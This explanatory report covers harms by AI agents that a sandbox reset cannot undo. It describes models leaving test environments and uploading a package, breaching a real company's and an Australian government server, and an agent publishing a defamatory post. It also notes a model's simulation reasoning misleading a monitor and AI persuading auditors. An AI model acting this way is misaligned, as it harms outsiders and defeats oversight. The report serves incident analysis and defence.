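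Anthropic also reran parts of the session, a method it calls resampling. The researchers cut the record off at a chosen action, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. They did this from action 58, when the model was still exploring and had done no harm, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. In some reruns they added signs that the environment was real, such as genuine certificate details, and in others signs that it was fake.

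The added evidence changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and signs of reality raised that share to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, depending on the condition, and the evidence again had no clear effect.

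When the researchers added a single line stating unambiguously that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The two results together suggest that Mythos 5 was prepared to go ahead unless it was certain that real systems were involved, which is a bad rule for actions that cannot be undone. The jump from 11% to 88% does not measure what the model believed, because a model that writes that a site may be real could still think this very unlikely.

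In one of the follow-up tests, a questioner interrupted the model at action 81 and asked how likely its target was to be real. The model answered 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% instead of stopping.

Suppose the first answer was honest. Let g be the value of solving the exercise and h the harm of uploading the package to the real internet. Uploading is worthwhile on average only if

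0.95g > 0.05h,

which means that h must be less than 19 times g. Failing a test costs almost nothing, while harmful code on strangers' computers can cost a great deal, so even at 5% the model should have stopped or at least checked. Anthropic notes that it never ran systematic tests of whether its surroundings were real.

The model also acknowledged a possible effect on the real world less often as the run went on. It did so in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the upload, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer, at 27% against 13%. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and considers its attempts to read the model's internal state inconclusive.

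Momentum explains some of this. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the bad behavior in the reruns may just continue what came before, because all of them start from a record in which the model has already left its sandbox. In the longer reruns, another model also made up the tools' responses.

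### Later tests with newer models

Anthropic built new tests that run each exercise from the beginning in a simulated internet. The exercise can be solved only by going outside its stated scope, and an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

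The newer models are clearly better on this test, but the rates are weak evidence of how often any of the models would cause harm in ordinary use, where few tasks are impossible and no auditor is pushing for a bad result. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A test that harms nobody has to be a simulation, so it can't directly show what a model would do if it knew that the people were real.

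Anthropic did not find a single cause for the behavior of Mythos 5, but it points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training runs, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was fake, and the website was in fact fake. A reset can remove everything an agent did in a simulation, but an agent that makes the same assumption on the real internet will treat permanent effects as temporary.

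The model's reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after a run, would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated references to a simulation led it to treat the actions as simulated. When the reasoning was removed from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Even a perfect review after the run would have come too late to keep the package off PyPI. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a monitor for cases where a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to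 be false.

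## Payments and records held by other organizations

Unlike an email, a payment can in principle be reversed, because the recipient can return an equal sum. Whether the operator gets its money back depends on how the agent paid, what the recipient chooses to do and sometimes what a court decides. Similarly, other organizations can often correct database records affected by an agent, but only if they know what happened.

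### When a payment becomes final

Finality is the point after which neither the payer nor its bank can withdraw a transfer. Laws and payment system rules fix this commit point in advance, mainly to protect recipients. Suppose the supplier has already spent the deposit on fish, and the fishmonger has paid its staff with that money. If the operator could still withdraw the deposit, the other two payments might have to be reversed as well. Finality prevents this domino effect, which here involves people instead of programs.

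The rules vary by country and by bank, but in outline they look like this:

| Method | When the payment becomes final | Who can reverse it after that | Grounds and time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop can cancel until it submits the payment for settlement, often the same day | The shop, with a refund, or the cardholder's bank, with a chargeback | Fraud, a double charge, goods that were faulty or never came; often up to 120 days |
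| Bank wire | When the recipient's bank accepts it, usually the same day | The recipient, or a court | Mistake or fraud; a lawsuit can take years |
| Instant payment | Within seconds | The recipient, after a request from the payer's bank | In the euro area, banks have ten business days to ask for a duplicate back and 13 months in cases of fraud |
| Blockchain transfer | After several more blocks, about an hour for Bitcoin | The recipient | None that anyone can enforce through the system itself |

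Card payments give the payer the longest time to object. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop through the card network, and the shop can contest this. But a chargeback requires fraud or some failure by the shop. An operator that gave its agent a card and regrets the purchase has a weak case, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the payer's bank can only ask it to cancel the payment. US law allows cancellation in a few cases, such as a duplicate, the wrong payee or too large a sum, but the recipient's bank doesn't have to agree. Instant payments arrive so quickly that a person reviewing the agent's work has no time to stop one.

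A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, usually with no central office that could reverse an entry. Each new block of entries makes the earlier ones harder to rewrite. In 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to change its ledger to return money that somebody had taken from an investment fund, but they would not do this for a small payment such as a caterer's deposit.

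### Citibank's $894 million mistake

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly wired about $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The error did not involve AI. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described how it happened in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, which meant collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, its staff wanted to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in the bank's software was to enter the loan as if Revlon were paying it all off, but direct the principal to an internal account. Keeping the principal in the bank required setting three fields. The employee who entered the payment set only one, and the two people who checked it also thought one was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but it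 didn't give an amount, and the checker expected the interest to leave anyway.

Citibank found the error in a routine check at about nine the next morning. It could not reverse the wire transfers, so that afternoon it began asking the lenders to return the principal. Managers acting for about 200 lenders sent back about $385 million, or 43% of it. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had good reason to keep the cash instead of exchanging it for a claim on Revlon.

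New York law normally requires people to return money they received by mistake, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. But a creditor may keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. In 2021 the trial court applied this exception to the Revlon lenders. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, and the court found that they had no notice. In September 2022 the appeals court overturned the ruling, finding that the lenders did have notice and that the loan was not yet due.

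Who kept about $500 million therefore depended partly on what some fund managers knew or should have guessed on two days in August. An employee of one had asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", but later testified that the question was about the report of the payment, not the payment itself. None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask.

Citibank noticed its mistake within 15 hours but took 28 months to settle with all ten, reaching an agreement in December 2022. Lawyers for both sides told the judge that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned by then, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The judge dismissed the case the following Monday but gave the parties 60 days to reopen it if the settlement fell through, Bloomberg (2022) reported.

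Citibank had two advantages that an agent's operator may not have. The court froze the disputed money soon after Citibank sued, so it was still there when the case ended. Citibank also had emails and screenshots showing what its staff had intended. An operator that has deleted its agent's sandbox may have to prove a mistake without the record of how the agent made it. The operator in the event example is also unlikely to sue for two years over 1,000 euros, so it depends on the supplier's terms or goodwill.

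### What a refund leaves changed

Suppose the supplier agrees to cancel, keeps a fee of 50 euros and returns the rest on day 15. The operator had 1,200 euros in its account when the agent paid.

| Day | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent pays the deposit | 200 euros |
| 1 | The operator cancels the order | 200 euros |
| 5 | The operator needs 600 euros to reserve a hall for another event and cannot pay | 200 euros |
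| 15 | The supplier returns 950 euros | 1,150 euros |

The fee is a smaller loss than the hall. If the supplier waived the fee, the balance would return to 1,200 euros on day 15, but another customer would still have the hall. The refund offsets the payment, but the operator still went two weeks without the money.

An operator that can borrow may barely notice the delay. Borrowing the missing 400 euros for ten days at 12% a year costs

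400 × 0.12 × 10/365 ≈ 1.32 euros.

But the operator has to know on day 5 that it is short of money and why. If the agent's notes were erased with the sandbox, the operator may not learn of the deposit until the bank refuses to pay for the hall.

### How a reset can lead to a second payment

A lost record can also lead an agent to pay the same deposit twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) examines how this happens when an agent crashes and the software restores it to an earlier point. Much of the paper concerns people who cause the crash on purpose, but an ordinary fault has the same effect.

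In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes. The software restores the agent to a state saved before the transfer. The payment now appears to the agent as still due, so it writes a new request with a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500. Nothing looks wrong in the bank's records, which show two ordinary transfers with different reference numbers.

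In an August 2026 paper on rollback that compared what agent products restore, Wu and colleagues call the general problem an "unrecorded external effect". This occurs when an action taken after a checkpoint changes the outside world, and returning to the checkpoint then removes the agent's record of the action. For example, a payment made after the checkpoint still exists, but the agent's restored state has no record of it.

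This can go wrong in two ways. The restored agent may repeat the action, as with Bob's money, or nobody may keep track of the first effect. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent asks a cloud company for a new credential and fails before recording its identifier. After the rollback, it gets another credential and keeps track of only that one. The first remains active, and nobody knows to cancel it.

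A full reset between episodes creates a larger mismatch of the same kind, because it removes every record in the sandbox, not just those made since the last checkpoint. It does the most harm when an operator resets the sandbox because something went wrong and then restarts the task.

### Why agents get past the usual safeguard

Payment services have a standard defense against accidental repeats, the idempotency key, which is a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request. (An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once.) The payer's program generates a label and sends it with the payment, and the service stores the label with the result. If the reply gets lost, the program resends the request with the same label, and the service returns the stored result without moving any money.

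This works only if the second request carries the same label as the first. An ordinary program can save the label before it sends the request and read it back after a crash. An agent that writes its own request makes up a new label each time, so the service cannot detect the repeat.

Zheng and colleagues stress that language models do not reproduce their own text exactly. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output even at the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A perfectly repeatable model would still produce different labels if it got them from a random number generator. A common kind of random label has 122 random bits, so a new one has about a 1 in 5 × 10³⁶ chance of matching the old one.

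The operator can avoid this by having the payment tool supply the label instead of the agent. The tool needs to base the label on something the agent cannot rephrase, such as an invoice number that the operator's own system assigned before the run. If the tool used the wording of the request, "deposit for June event" and "June event deposit" would get different labels. Using only the payee and the sum would solve that problem, but it would also block a legitimate second payment of 1,000 euros to the same supplier. The tool's records have to be outside the sandbox, or the reset will remove them too. Services also discard old labels after a while, so even a correct label may not prevent a second payment if the agent repeats the task a month later.

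### How often payments and other actions repeat

To see whether this happens in practice, Zheng and colleagues collected reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks, the toolkits and products for building and running agents. They found problems with repeated or leftover effects in all 12, and at least 45 reported issues in total. CrewAI users reported whole jobs running twice and emails going out again. Users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after a retry. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that it can repeat actions when it resumes and called this hard to fix. Google warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it.

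None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the problem occurs, because popular products attract more complaints and nobody counted the runs that went well.

The researchers also ran a small experiment with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent made transfers at a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The researchers placed a checkpoint just before the payment and restored the agent to it afterwards. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

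The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates. We can learn less from the 100% rate, because the researchers chose the restore point most likely to cause a repeat and used one fairly small model. A more careful agent might check the account's recent transactions before paying, which would help if the bank already listed the first payment.

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. For example, a manager might approve one deletion of a customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use approval code. After a restore, the agent has the code again and no memory of using it. In two tests, a server that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it a second time. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every repeat, because the restore could not change the list.

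Wu and colleagues looked for all kinds of rollback failures in 1,735 task runs across five frameworks and found an unrecorded external effect in only 40 of them, or 2.3%. They attribute the low rate to the tasks, most of which involved local files, databases or simulated environments and used no outside service. The rate would presumably be higher for an agent that books, buys and sends messages all day.

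Neither acting first nor recording first is safe by itself. An agent that pays and then crashes before recording the payment will pay again when it is restored. If it instead records the payment and crashes before paying, the restored agent will treat the deposit as paid and the supplier will never get it. Wu and colleagues built 96 small jobs involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the two steps in each. Acting first went wrong in 90 jobs and recording first in 93. These rates are high because every job had a failure at the worst moment.

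Paying an invoice and recording the payment become much safer with a label that survives a crash. The payment tool first writes a note outside the sandbox, "about to pay invoice 417 with label K". It then pays with label K and writes "paid". If it finds only the first note after a crash, it sends the payment again with K. The bank either makes the payment for the first time or returns the stored result, so the invoice isn't paid twice. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of coordination with outside services, but many services, such as ordinary email, don't offer it.

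*ACRFence* proposes software for services of that kind. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second AI model would compare the agent's new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as a logged action, such as a transfer of $500 to Bob, the software would return the old result without contacting the bank. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone confirmed that this was a new action. Zheng and colleagues did not build the system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. A wrong match would stop a payment that somebody was owed.

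### Changed data, disclosed data and leaked credentials

An agent that gets into another organization's database can cause three kinds of harm. If it changes data, the owner can restore the old values from a backup, provided the owner has one and knows which values changed. If it copies private data, nobody can make that data secret again. If it obtains credentials, such as passwords or access keys, the owner can replace them, which makes the old ones useless.

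Claude Opus 4.7 did all three to a real company. This was one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed alongside the harmful software package, and the one it considered most serious in its effects. The model's task was to find the name of a certain user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, which it could reach because of the same kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic's September assessment lists what the model did next in the most aggressive of four runs.

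| What the model did | Kind of harm | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the email addresses of all users | Disclosed data | Warn the users |
| Read user data and found secrets | Disclosed data and leaked credentials | Replace the credentials |
| Deleted a user account | Changed data | Restore it from a backup |
| Copied users' chat histories | Disclosed data | Warn the users |

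The model counted 433 users and described them in its reasoning as real. It continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The company's database was missing an account, and the model also found users in it with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" ("CTF" stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects other AI instances created them. The model took such an entry as a possible clue to the answer it was looking for. Whoever cleans up the database therefore has to look for false users as well as missing ones, and a backup made between two runs could have both problems.

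The most anyone can do about the copied chats is limit the number of copies. Deleting the sandbox removes any copies in its files. But the agent's working record includes what its tools returned, so Anthropic's saved record of the run, which it needed to find out what had happened, may also contain private data. If the agent was the only reader and Anthropic deleted every copy, the users might suffer no harm, though they would have to trust Anthropic's account.

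The leaked credentials could be misused for as long as they stayed valid. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report dated from April, about three months before Anthropic notified the organizations, so some credentials may have been open to misuse for that long.

### What would have stopped the model

Anthropic questioned copies of the model at various points in the record. They said the company was real 89% of the time, and that they had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, they acknowledged every time that it didn't. Such a pointed question partly suggests its own answer, but the model clearly had the information it needed. It rarely used that information, raising the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

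Anthropic also resampled this run, as it did with Mythos 5. In unmodified reruns, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of cases. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firm operator instruction prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

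Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was real, and a plain statement about permission changed its behavior. System owners can easily post such a notice, but they shouldn't depend on it, since the model still acted in nearly a quarter of reruns and other models may respond differently.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent in the Opus 4.7 case was working on a break-in exercise, whereas an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government server in June 2026 was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

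Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

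OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. If this account is complete, the agent's only change was the test file, which the agency could delete. The disclosed data was technical, and some of it would lose its value once the agency fixed the weakness. The weakness predated the agent, so restoring the server to an earlier state would not have removed it.

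The response took much longer than the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the server | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
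| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorized access to government websites and for its handling of the response.

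### Who finds the damage, pays for it and reports it

Reconstructing such an incident usually requires both the operator and the owner of the data. The operator has the agent's record, which shows what the agent tried and what came back. The owner has the server logs and knows what the data means. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the operator found the incident first, by searching old records. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age.

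Even after a detailed email from the operator, the system's owner has to check what happened, and establishing that an agent did little harm can take as much work as repairing the harm would have. Services Australia's security staff spent several days checking whether the weakness was real, strengthening their systems and looking for anything else the agent might have done, with analysts working overnight. The breach turned out to be minor, as far as anyone has said. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, also report that the agents did not reach individual medical records.

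The owner normally pays for this first and may try to recover the cost afterwards. OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defenses and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). That may prevent or shorten the next incident, but it does not pay for the hours Services Australia spent on this one. A smaller organization with no security team would have to hire one, and would be much less likely to get a public apology and a fund.

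Operators face similar repair costs within their own businesses. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did, and 42% had lost revenue because of agent failures.

Reporting duties fit these cases badly. Data breach laws generally require the organization that holds personal data to tell the authorities, and often the people affected. In the European Union, for example, it has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authorities. If the organization doesn't notice the breach, it won't report it, and the agent's operator may have no duty to do so even if it knows exactly what the agent took, because it never held the data. How existing rules apply to an AI agent's break-in is still uncertain. The law firm Sparke Helmore has analyzed how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may cover unauthorized access by AI, which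 it treats as a new category of risk.

OpenAI sent its warning to the agency's public inbox for reporting security problems, where nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Calling a named official would have been quicker, but that delay made up less than two of the 88 days before the agency confirmed the weakness. As far as the documents show, OpenAI went 54 days without recording the incident, then took another 29 days to tell the agency.

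## Beliefs formed in people

A company cannot restore what a supplier's staff believed before they read an agent's email, the way it can restore a deleted account from a backup or replace a leaked password. If the email was wrong, the operator can send a correction, but the staff often remain partly influenced by the original.

### What a correction leaves behind

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment on it, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire and then answered questions about the story. An early message implied that flammable materials carelessly stored in a closet had caused the fire, and a later one corrected this. In experiments of this kind, people asked to explain explosions during the fire often still mention these materials. They do so even when they demonstrably remember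 the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

Researchers can compare people who read a false claim and a correction, people who read only the claim, and people who never saw it. The last group shows what full restoration would look like. A correction usually makes people rely less on the claim, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that it often fails to reduce their reliance to the level of people who never saw the claim.

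Estimates of how much misinformation still affects people after a correction differ widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 52 samples, measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08, and corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 in the other direction. People who had read a correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 from people who had never seen the claim. (These figures come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting the second from the first doesn't give exactly the third.) Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining effect, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

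A review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) gives two explanations for the effect. People may never have worked the correction into their understanding of the event, or they may remember both versions but recall the old one more easily. In either case, the correction adds to memory without removing the old version.

Corrections are still worth sending, but some work better than others. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the discredited cause if the correction offered another one, such as arson. Suppose the event-planning agent tells the supplier that the operator is postponing the event because it has run out of money. Correcting this with "the hall has a leaking roof" gives the supplier the real reason, which "please ignore that" does not. Chan and colleagues also found that detailed corrections had larger effects, although more misinformation persisted in the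 same studies. The layout seems to matter less, according to *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021).

False negative claims may be harder to correct than false positive ones. In an experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections removed the effect of positive misinformation but only part of the effect of negative misinformation. The corrections were about equally strong in both cases, but the negative misinformation had a larger initial effect. For example, if false praise raises an opinion by 1 point, a false accusation lowers it by 2, and a correction reverses 1 point of either, the accusation still has a 1-point effect after the correction. Correcting an agent's false accusation may therefore not fully restore people's opinion of the accused.

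### How long an AI's persuasion lasts

An agent can also change someone's mind by arguing with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. The AI in that study argued against false beliefs, but an effect that lasted as long would be a problem if an agent had argued someone into one.

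Most of the larger studies since then have found that the effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults discuss political opinions with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing in favor of immigration was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate, both immediately and five weeks later.

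The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and contacted the targets of the persuasion again five to ten months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) included a shorter follow-up in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, after a test in which a chatbot portrayed social media favorably. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured intellectual humility, which is closer to a habit of mind than an opinion.

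| Study | Subject | People | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | Intellectual humility | 400 at the start | 2 weeks | 0.187 scale points | 0.187 scale points |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 2,504 at follow-up | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 3,412 at follow-up | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points |
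| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy issues | 2,782 at follow-up | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points out of 100 |

The share of the effect that remained was about 100%, 60%, 57% and 14%. The subjects and methods differ too much for us to read these figures as a smooth decline. Results from smaller or shorter studies conflict even for the first two weeks. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) found no lasting positive effect after one week in three countries. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect on moral judgments was somewhat larger after two weeks than at first, but with only about 50 participants this could easily be chance.

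An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone stayed about 2 points from where they started, or that one person in 20 stayed 38 points away while the rest went back completely. The second is more worrying if that person is a judge or a hospital administrator.

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested persuasion as a small part of ordinary chatbot use. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of these users never encountered the subject.

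An agent that mentions politics while ordering food is unlikely to change anyone's political views. But the supplier has no earlier opinion about how many guests the operator expects, and no particular reason to doubt the agent's email. Experiments on political opinions probably understate how easily an agent can create beliefs about details like the guest count.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

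In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed the submission. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The maintainers had also set this task aside to help new programmers learn.

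The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity, and closing the submission to protect a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed what it had done, including "Made it a permanent public record".

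The agent posted an apology dated the same day as the attack. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent calls its response "personal and unfair" and says the real reason for the rejection was that the task was reserved for new human contributors. By the standards of the warehouse-fire research, this was a decent correction because it replaced the false explanation with a true one. But it was a separate post, so someone who had read only the attack would not have seen it.

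It is unclear whether anyone took down the original post. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that someone had, though a copy remained in the public change history of the agent's website. Shambaugh later wrote that the post had stayed up after the apology.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal, he has a stake in the matter, and commenters may not be typical readers. Some may have sided with the agent because they dislike the rule, without believing what it wrote about Shambaugh. Still, one would expect this pattern if many people had read the accusation but not the reply.

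The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to accept from anyone. Readers who had already concluded that Matplotlib rejected good code out of prejudice would have learned this only if they came back.

On February 13, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The site admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated them. It removed the article after two days and later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

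After Ars Technica retracted and removed its article, some people concluded that the story of the agent was untrue, so Shambaugh asked the publication to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. He had also written his own account on the day of the attack, hoping to get the truth out before the accusation spread, and thought this had worked "for now". He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how such agents work and had hours to spend on a reply.

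The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. The operator said the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. This setup did not protect Shambaugh. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and The Decoder reports that the operator apologized. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed the attack and 5% that a human had posed as an agent. The agent has since stopped posting on GitHub. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, since that would have removed part of the evidence without changing what anyone believed.

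### Belief, decisions and trust

Correcting a belief does not reverse what people did while they held it. Suppose the event-planning agent tells the supplier on Monday to expect 300 guests, when the right number is 80. The supplier buys fish for 300 on Tuesday, and the operator corrects the number on Wednesday. The supplier now believes the right number but still has too much fish. It may also trust the operator less and insist on a phone call before accepting the next order, partly because the correction revealed that the first message was unreliable.

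The results of a decision can last longer than the persuasion that led to it. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect from the earlier conversation, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

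In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, the covert chatbot barely changed users' opinions, but they were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, even though they rated it about equally trustworthy. The damage can also spread to uninvolved systems. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned people that a chatbot was politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions. The stronger warning reduced participants' willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20 standard deviations and their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

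Ars Technica's readers could correct a false belief about what Shambaugh had said, but the reporter had lost their job and the site had lost some of its readers' trust. Shambaugh thought the loss of trust was healthy, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reason to win them back. He saw no comparable way to hold an anonymous agent accountable.

### What the operator remembers

The operator's memory is also outside state, so one episode can affect the next through it. Suppose the agent ends its run by reporting that it has planned the whole event and negotiated a 20% discount. The operator is impressed, deletes the sandbox and starts a new run. The files are back to L₀, but the operator may now give the agent a larger budget, write looser instructions or check its work less carefully. If the discount turns out not to exist, the operator may do the opposite.

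This happened on a small scale with the agent MJ Rathbun. After it reported the negative feedback about its post, its operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent's mistake had changed its later instructions, and resetting the virtual machine would not have changed them back.

People can also form an impression gradually, without anyone trying to create it. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had people use the chatbot for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The increase is small, and familiarity could explain part of it, but an operator may work with an agent for much longer than four weeks.

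The consequences are more serious if the person who remembers is an evaluator who grades the agent's work or decides whether it is safe to use. In training, those grades may become the agent's reward. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad objectives could use persuasion to sway the people who audit them. Their experiments tested members of the public on policy issues, not auditors, but two of the results should worry anyone who grades an agent by reading its reports.

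The people in those experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. The number of claims mattered much more. Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When held to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. An operator could therefore ask for short reports and check each claim against the agent's record, though nobody has shown that a length limit protects an evaluator in the same way.

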